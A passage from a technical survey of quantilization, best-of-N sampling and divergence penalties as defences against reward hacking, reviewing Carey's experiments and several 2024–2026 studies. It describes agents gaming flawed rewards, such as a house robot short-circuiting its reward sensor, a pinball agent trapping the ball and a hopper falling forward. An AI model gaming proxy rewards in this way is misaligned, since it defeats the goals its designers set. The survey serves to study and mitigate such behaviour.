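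If the costs of separate choices simply add up, quantilizing each choice is safe enough, because the total cost is still at most 1/q times the demonstrator's. Taylor showed how badly that assumption can fail with the example of an AI system that buys or sells one share every minute. The base distribution makes buying and selling equally likely. Another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. A system whose trades spelled out a dangerous AI program would make each trade at most twice as often as the base distribution does, so if costs were additive, it would be only twice as costly. The additive assumption therefore doesn't rule out this sequence, although independent quantilizers would not produce it.

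The usual remedy, which Shah also favoured, is to treat a whole plan as one action, as Carey does with policies. A one-in-a-million quantilizer would then choose from the best millionth of the plans a person might make. It could be certain to cause a particular disaster only if a person's plan would cause it at least one time in a million. Shah thought it quite plausible that this excludes really bad outcomes.

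Quantilizing over whole plans takes a lot of data, however. Carey noted that his agents had only samples from the base distribution, not the distribution itself. If a designer has recordings of 500 complete episodes, the top 1% is only five episodes. The plan must also be long enough to include every choice whose harms might combine. An agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer to each day's plan can be a thousand times as likely as the demonstrator to produce a harmful combination over three days.

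### Assuming more about the environment

Two other approaches to long tasks replace some of this data with assumptions about the environment. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses no demonstrator and instead assumes that only a limited number of states (situations the agent can be in) give a false reward. In one of its examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

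Their rewards run from 0 to 1, and at most a fraction f of the states are corrupt. They also assumed that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that good states are common: at most a tenth of states have a reward below 0.1, at most half have one below 0.5, and so on. The agent wanders until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. At least a fraction 1 − δ of all states qualify, so even if every corrupt state is among them and is truly worth nothing, the average true reward is at least

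δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ))

This is highest at δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent should accept states with a reading of at least 0.968, and its reward is then at most about 0.06 below the best possible. An ordinary reinforcement learner can lose almost all of the possible reward under the same assumptions, because the highest reading may be in a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues proved that this can also happen to an agent that uses the observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones.

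A uniform distribution works here because corrupt states are rare, but it has to be uniform over states rather than actions. Suppose one action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, and 99 actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of zero. An agent that picks uniformly among the actions will end up in the corrupt state 99% of the time, while one that picks uniformly between the two states will do so half the time.

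Sampling from high-scoring policies can fail for the same reason, since many policies may collect their reward from one corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore designed a more general agent that samples among policies whose rewards come from separate sets of states. It would have to estimate the value of every policy that depends only on the current state, and they described it as unsuitable for practical use. Carey's whole-policy approach avoids the problem of shared corrupt states if human demonstrators seldom exploit them, no matter how many ways there are to reach them.

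In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, kept the demonstrator but assumed that hidden losses belong to individual states and add up over time. The only thing that then matters is how much time the agent spends in each state, with later moments counting for less. Kosoy called a policy quantilal if it maximizes

average explicit reward − k × (largest ratio of the agent's time in a state to the demonstrator's)

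This has the same form as Carey's guarantee for c = 0, with the largest time ratio in place of 1/q. If the demonstrator spends 2% of the time in some state and the agent spends 10%, the ratio for that state is five, no matter how many decisions the agent made. Kosoy also proved that computing a quantilal policy takes polynomial time, so it is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

The calculation requires a finite set of states, a known model of how actions lead from one state to another, and a known amount of time that the demonstrator spends in each state. Hidden benefits must be zero, as in Taylor's original setting. Each state must also contain everything that determines the loss. In the share-trading example, the harm depends on the whole sequence of trades, so each state would have to include all the trades so far. A million trades have 2^1,000,000 possible sequences,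 and a policy that always produced the dangerous one would have an extremely large time ratio in its final state.

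## How quantilization and similar methods perform in practice

In his experiments, Carey ranked whole episodes, which requires many recordings but no model of the environment. He adapted three tasks from OpenAI Gym, a library of standard test problems for reinforcement learning, and gave the agent a flawed reward in each. The "RR" in the tasks' names stands for "robust reward".

### Carey's three tasks

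In Mountain Car-RR, a car in a valley must reach a flag on the right-hand hill. It loses one point of true performance at every time step, so finishing quickly is best. The explicit reward is how far to the right the car is at each step. Reaching the flag ends the episode, so an agent can collect more of this reward by staying on the hill short of the flag.

In Hopper-RR, a simulated one-legged robot must hop forward. True performance is the distance it covers plus the length of the episode. The explicit reward is the robot's average forward lean at the ankle, which correlated with good performance in the human demonstrations.

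In Video Pinball-RR, the explicit reward is the score in an Atari pinball game. A player can run up the score by trapping the ball between the upper-right bumpers and nudging the table to keep it there. True performance is the score minus a penalty for the share of time the ball spends between those bumpers.

For each quantilizer, Carey trained a neural network to predict the player's next action in the top fraction of recorded human games. The imitator learned the same way, but from all the games. The optimizers were the reinforcement learning algorithms SARSA, PPO and Rainbow.

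| Task | Recorded games | Games in the top 1% | Optimizer | What the optimizer learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR | 901 | 9 | SARSA | To stay on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper-RR | 3,835 | 38 | PPO | To lean forward and fall over |
| Video Pinball-RR | 380 | 4 | Rainbow | To trap the ball |

The pinball games came from a public dataset of human play. Carey and a student volunteer recorded the Hopper games in about four hours, but the individual counts he gives for the two players (1,462 and 2,273) add up to 100 fewer than his total. His description of the method gives a range for q of 0.125 to 0.5, but his results, which use five random seeds, cover values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

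### Better than optimizing, but rarely better than imitating

All three optimizers earned a high explicit reward but did badly on true performance. The quantilizers beat them on every task but compared much less favourably with imitation. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than the imitator, but quantilizers with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

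Carey's results support the claim that quantilization beat reinforcement learning in all three environments, but not that it beat imitation in all three. He nevertheless wrote in his abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", and according to the description released with the code, it beat both methods in every environment.

Quantilization did best in Hopper, although Carey expected it to do best in Video Pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The guarantee applied there because trapping the ball can only make true performance worse than the score. In the other two tasks, he treated the implicit reward as unlimited in both directions.

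Theorem 5 limits only a quantilizer's worst-case hidden loss, and at q = 0.01 that limit is 100 times the demonstrators' hidden loss, so it does not guarantee that any given quantilizer will beat imitation in Video Pinball. The pinball networks also appear not to have been quantilizing. An exact quantilizer's average explicit reward cannot fall as q shrinks. This reward rose as q shrank in Mountain Car and Hopper, but Carey found no clear trend in Video Pinball. The networks there probably failed to reproduce the top-scoring games, which is unsurprising with four games to learn from, so the result is weak evidence about quantilization itself.

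Mountain Car is better evidence against the method, because the explicit reward rose but true performance did not. A player who lingers on the right-hand hill before finishing can earn more explicit reward than one who finishes faster.

The trained agent succeeded in Hopper, which had the most data and an explicit reward that tracked true performance among the demonstrators. But the players could push each joint only with a force of −1, 0 or 1, while the agent applied the average of the predicted forces, which could be 0.3, for example. No player applied such a force, so by Theorem 6 the agent would have had no guarantee even if hidden benefits had been limited.

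### Best-of-N sampling

With a language model, data is no longer scarce, because the model can generate thousands of outputs and the designer can use one directly without training a second network. The usual method is best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs, scores each with a proxy reward and keeps the highest-scoring one.

This is not quantilization, but it also limits the probability ratio. An output can win only if it is among the N draws. The chance that a particular output a appears at least once is at most N × D(a), so its probability ratio is at most N. Carey's proof for hidden benefits with an upper limit c needs nothing else, so it applies with N in place of 1/q:

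E[U*] ≥ E[U] − kN − (N − 1)c

Best-of-N gets less explicit reward on average than a quantilizer with the same limit on how much it can multiply an output's base probability. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives the ratio of an output's probability under best-of-N to its base probability as N × u^(N−1), where u is the output's reward rank in the base distribution, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The ratio reaches its limit of N only at the top rank. The average rank under best-of-N is N/(N + 1), or about 0.91 for N = 10, while a 0.1-quantilizer, which also has a limit of 10, averages 0.95.

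A true quantilizer need not take much more computation than best-of-10. The designer could draw one large batch to estimate the score that only a tenth of outputs exceed, then draw new outputs until one exceeds it. After the first step, this takes ten draws on average, the same number that best-of-10 uses.

### Penalties for moving away from the base model

Carey objects that combining imitation with optimization can lead to unlimited losses. This objection holds for an agent that always picks exactly 9.7, but a combined algorithm can also choose at random, as language models do.

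In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a language model to score well on a learned model of human preferences, usually with a penalty for moving away from the base model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, most implementations in 2026 use a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of the probability ratio over the trained model's own outputs. With a penalty of weight λ, the ideal result is a random policy that takes each action with probability proportional to

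D(a) × exp(U(a)/λ)

This policy never takes an action that the demonstrator never takes, and it makes no action more than exp((max U − min U)/λ) times as likely as the demonstrator does. Hidden losses are therefore bounded if the explicit reward is bounded, the demonstrations are adequate, and hidden benefits are limited. So Carey's objection does not apply to this kind of mixture.

The bound can still be too large to be useful. Suppose the demonstrator in the ten-action example took the eleventh action, with its explicit reward of 100, once in a billion times. With λ = 1, the KL-penalized agent would take it almost every time, because the factor of exp(100) far outweighs the small probability. A 0.2-quantilizer would take it at most five times in a billion.

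An alternative is to penalize the χ² divergence, which is the probability ratio averaged over the agent's own choices, minus 1. The ideal policy then has a ratio of (U − M)/β for actions with U above a threshold M and zero for the rest, where β sets the strength of the penalty. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) added this penalty to a standard method for training on preferences with a one-line change, and proved that it reduces overoptimization.

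The ten-action example, without the eleventh action, shows how the methods compare on Carey's guarantee when k = 0.2 and there are no hidden benefits:

| Strategy | Average explicit reward | Largest probability ratio | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2-quantilizer | 9.50 | 5.0 | 8.50 |
| χ² penalty, β = 0.6 | 9.33 | 5.0 | 8.33 |
| Best-of-10 | 9.51 | 6.5 | 8.21 |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 9.42 | 6.3 | 8.15 |
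| Imitator | 5.50 | 1.0 | 5.30 |

The quantilizer performs best, as it must by Theorem 6, but all the methods that use the explicit reward perform similarly and do much better than imitation.

Best-of-N can rank slightly above quantilization if the designer compares them at equal KL divergence from the base model. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, cite an upper bound of log N − 1 + 1/N for best-of-N, or 1.4 for N = 10. A 0.1-quantilizer has a divergence of log 10, or 2.3. Best-of-N could use 26 draws without exceeding that, which would give it an average rank of 0.96, compared with the quantilizer's 0.95. But it could then take a particular harmful action up to 26 times as often as the base model, compared with up to ten times for the quantilizer.

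### Rare and extreme errors

A trained model can have a small KL divergence from its base model and still make some actions far more likely. Suppose the base model takes a disastrous action once in a billion times and training raises that to once in a thousand. The action becomes a million times more likely, but the KL divergence is only 0.013. The χ² divergence is about 1,000, compared with 9 for a 0.1-quantilizer, so a χ² penalty would discourage the change much more strongly.

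*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail entirely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than exponentially. A policy can take the outputs with a proxy reward above a huge number t and raise their total probability to about 1/t. This adds about 1 to the average proxy reward however large t is, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. By raising the probability a little more, a policy can reach any average proxy reward with almost no penalty and no gain in true reward. But if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, relaxing the penalty can raise true reward without limit.

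They also considered an agent that samples only outputs above a proxy threshold, much as a quantilizer does. If the proxy's errors are independent of true reward and have sufficiently heavy tails, the agent's average true reward falls back to the base model's as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q would then risk a larger hidden loss for almost no benefit.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. For example, the scores that one model gave to 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal. They warned that future rewards might be different, and that the KL penalty alone could not explain why RLHF had worked so far.

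Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and χ² penalties in training, with five seeds and the best penalty strength for each method. In their language model task, the median true reward was 16.37 for the base model, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. The results for the two penalties are too close to tell apart, since the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27.

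In a simulation of insulin treatment, the result depended more on what the penalty compared than on whether it used KL or χ² divergence. A KL penalty on individual actions did slightly worse than the base policy (−73.4 against −72.6, in thousands), because slightly smaller doses at each step added up to dangerous glucose levels. A KL penalty on how often the agent reached each combination of state and action gave −48.9, and a χ² penalty on the same quantity gave −47.6. Like Kosoy's quantilal policies, these penalties depend on the states the agent reaches, so they account for small changes that accumulate.

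### Drawing more samples from language models

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how true performance changes as N grows. None tested an actual quantilizer, but all their methods choose among N draws, so the probability ratio for each choice is at most N.

Khalaf and colleagues first built an artificial case from 60,000 responses to a single prompt. The proxy was correct except among its highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower true reward. Best-of-N improved at first and then got worse as N grew. They compared best-of-N with soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N draws at random but favours higher scores. Even when the proxy was wrong only in the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen setting gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from around N = 50. A 0.05-quantilizer would do badly in that case, because it would draw only from the responses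 the proxy misjudges.

They then trained small proxy models on the judgments of a larger reward model, which they treated as the true reward, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true reward again rose and then fell, but a well-chosen N or softness of selection avoided the fall. Their tuning method needs a sample of true rewards, which Carey's agent doesn't have. A designer with such a sample can measure the hidden losses among high-scoring outputs instead of preparing for the worst losses that k-adequacy permits.

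Their theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as N grows is too broad as stated. Suppose outputs are good only if they rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1% by proxy reward. Best-of-N then gives a good output 40% of the time at N = 1, 61% at N = 3, 5% at N = 50 and 99% at N = 5,000. So a designer who sees performance fall as N grows can't be sure that it will keep falling.

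Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, drew up to 512 answers from a small Llama model on three sets of reasoning problems. They also tested a penalty for unusual answers. A second network learned to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and its error on a new answer served as a measure of how unusual that answer was. The table gives accuracy at the best N, followed by accuracy at N = 512:

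| Problems | Proxy reward only | Proxy reward and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, ignoring the proxy reward altogether gave the best results. The penalty works by improving the ranking and does not change the limit of N. The reward model ranked a long wrong answer first out of 1,000 in one example and a short correct answer 976th in another.

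In Carey's terms, the wrong answer has a large hidden loss and the correct answer has a large hidden benefit. If the true reward and a rescaled proxy both run from 0 to 1, the hidden benefit can be close to 1. With c = 1, the guarantee from Carey's formula is no higher than zero, even for N = 2. His theorem is therefore consistent with these results but would not have helped anyone choose N.

An assumption about average squared error gives a more useful limit on the loss from misjudged answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that if this error is ε² under the base model, the loss grows roughly as √N × ε, not in proportion to N. The same reasoning gives ε/√q for a quantilizer. Huang, Block and colleagues also proved that best-of-N can lose this much, and designed a sampling method based on the χ² penalty whose guarantee does not get worse as N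 grows. Yu and colleagues judged that method too conservative because it seldom beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, tried to get the advantages of both. They tested three language models and four reward models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with N up to 1,024. Best-of-N and soft best-of-N eventually lost true reward while the proxy kept rising, and the χ² method stopped improving early. Their own method looks at the scores for each prompt. It selects aggressively when very high scores are rare and cautiously when many answers score near the maximum. It reached higher true reward than the χ² method and avoided the later decline. (They call the second pattern heavy-tailed, but it concerns bounded scores, not the unlimited errors that Kwa and colleagues studied.)

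Carey's framework suggests that a quantilizer could use a different q for each prompt, although the designer would still have to know k and c. When many answers score near the maximum, selecting more strictly gains little explicit reward but still increases the possible hidden loss. With k + c = 0.01 and scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the threshold rule gives a best q of 0.14. If the scores cluster near the maximum, so that the chance of being within x of it is x^0.1, the best q is 0.66.

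### Robots with an imperfect verifier

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied the same question in simulated robots. A fixed model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a verifier predicted the outcome of each and scored it for safety and progress. They ran 60 tasks ten times each, with three kinds of error in the verifier.

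With a perfect verifier, raising N from 1 to 75 increased the share of episodes that the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8%, and cut safety violations from 10.3% to 4.5%. With imperfect verifiers, safe completion averaged 47.0% and violations averaged 9.1%. More samples still helped overall, but most of the gain in safety disappeared. Results got worse on some tasks. In one group involving simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% between N = 30 and N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose that group after seeing the results.

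They also compared ordinary best-of-N ("hard" selection) with soft selection at N = 75. The soft results below are for the settings that they highlighted for each error:

| Error in the verifier | Safe completion, hard → soft | Violations, hard → soft |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |

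Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so chance may explain part of a four-point difference, and no single degree of softness was best throughout. But the direction fits Carey's analysis, because soft selection lowers the limit on the probability ratio. If scores run from 0 to 1 and each draw's chance of selection is proportional to exp(β × score), the ratio is at most

N/(1 + (N − 1) × exp(−β))

Aminian and colleagues proved that the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of this number. For N = 75 and β = 2, the number is 6.8 instead of 75. They too found that soft selection helps most when the proxy is poor.

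Carey's guarantee rules out almost nothing over a whole episode here. The robot chooses again after every five steps, up to 40 times, so the probability ratio for a complete episode could be as high as 75^40. Violations changed only modestly, which shows that ordinary errors can be far from the worst case.

However, hidden losses became more common as N grew. Khattar and colleagues took saved decisions from the runs with noisy object positions and considered only movements that the verifier predicted to be safe. Choosing the highest-scoring of these led to a violation in 95 decisions when there were five candidates and in 161 when there were 75. A stricter safety filter based on the same predictions would not have caught these violations. A quantilizer with the same verifier could also make such mistakes, within its usual limit of 1/q for each decision.
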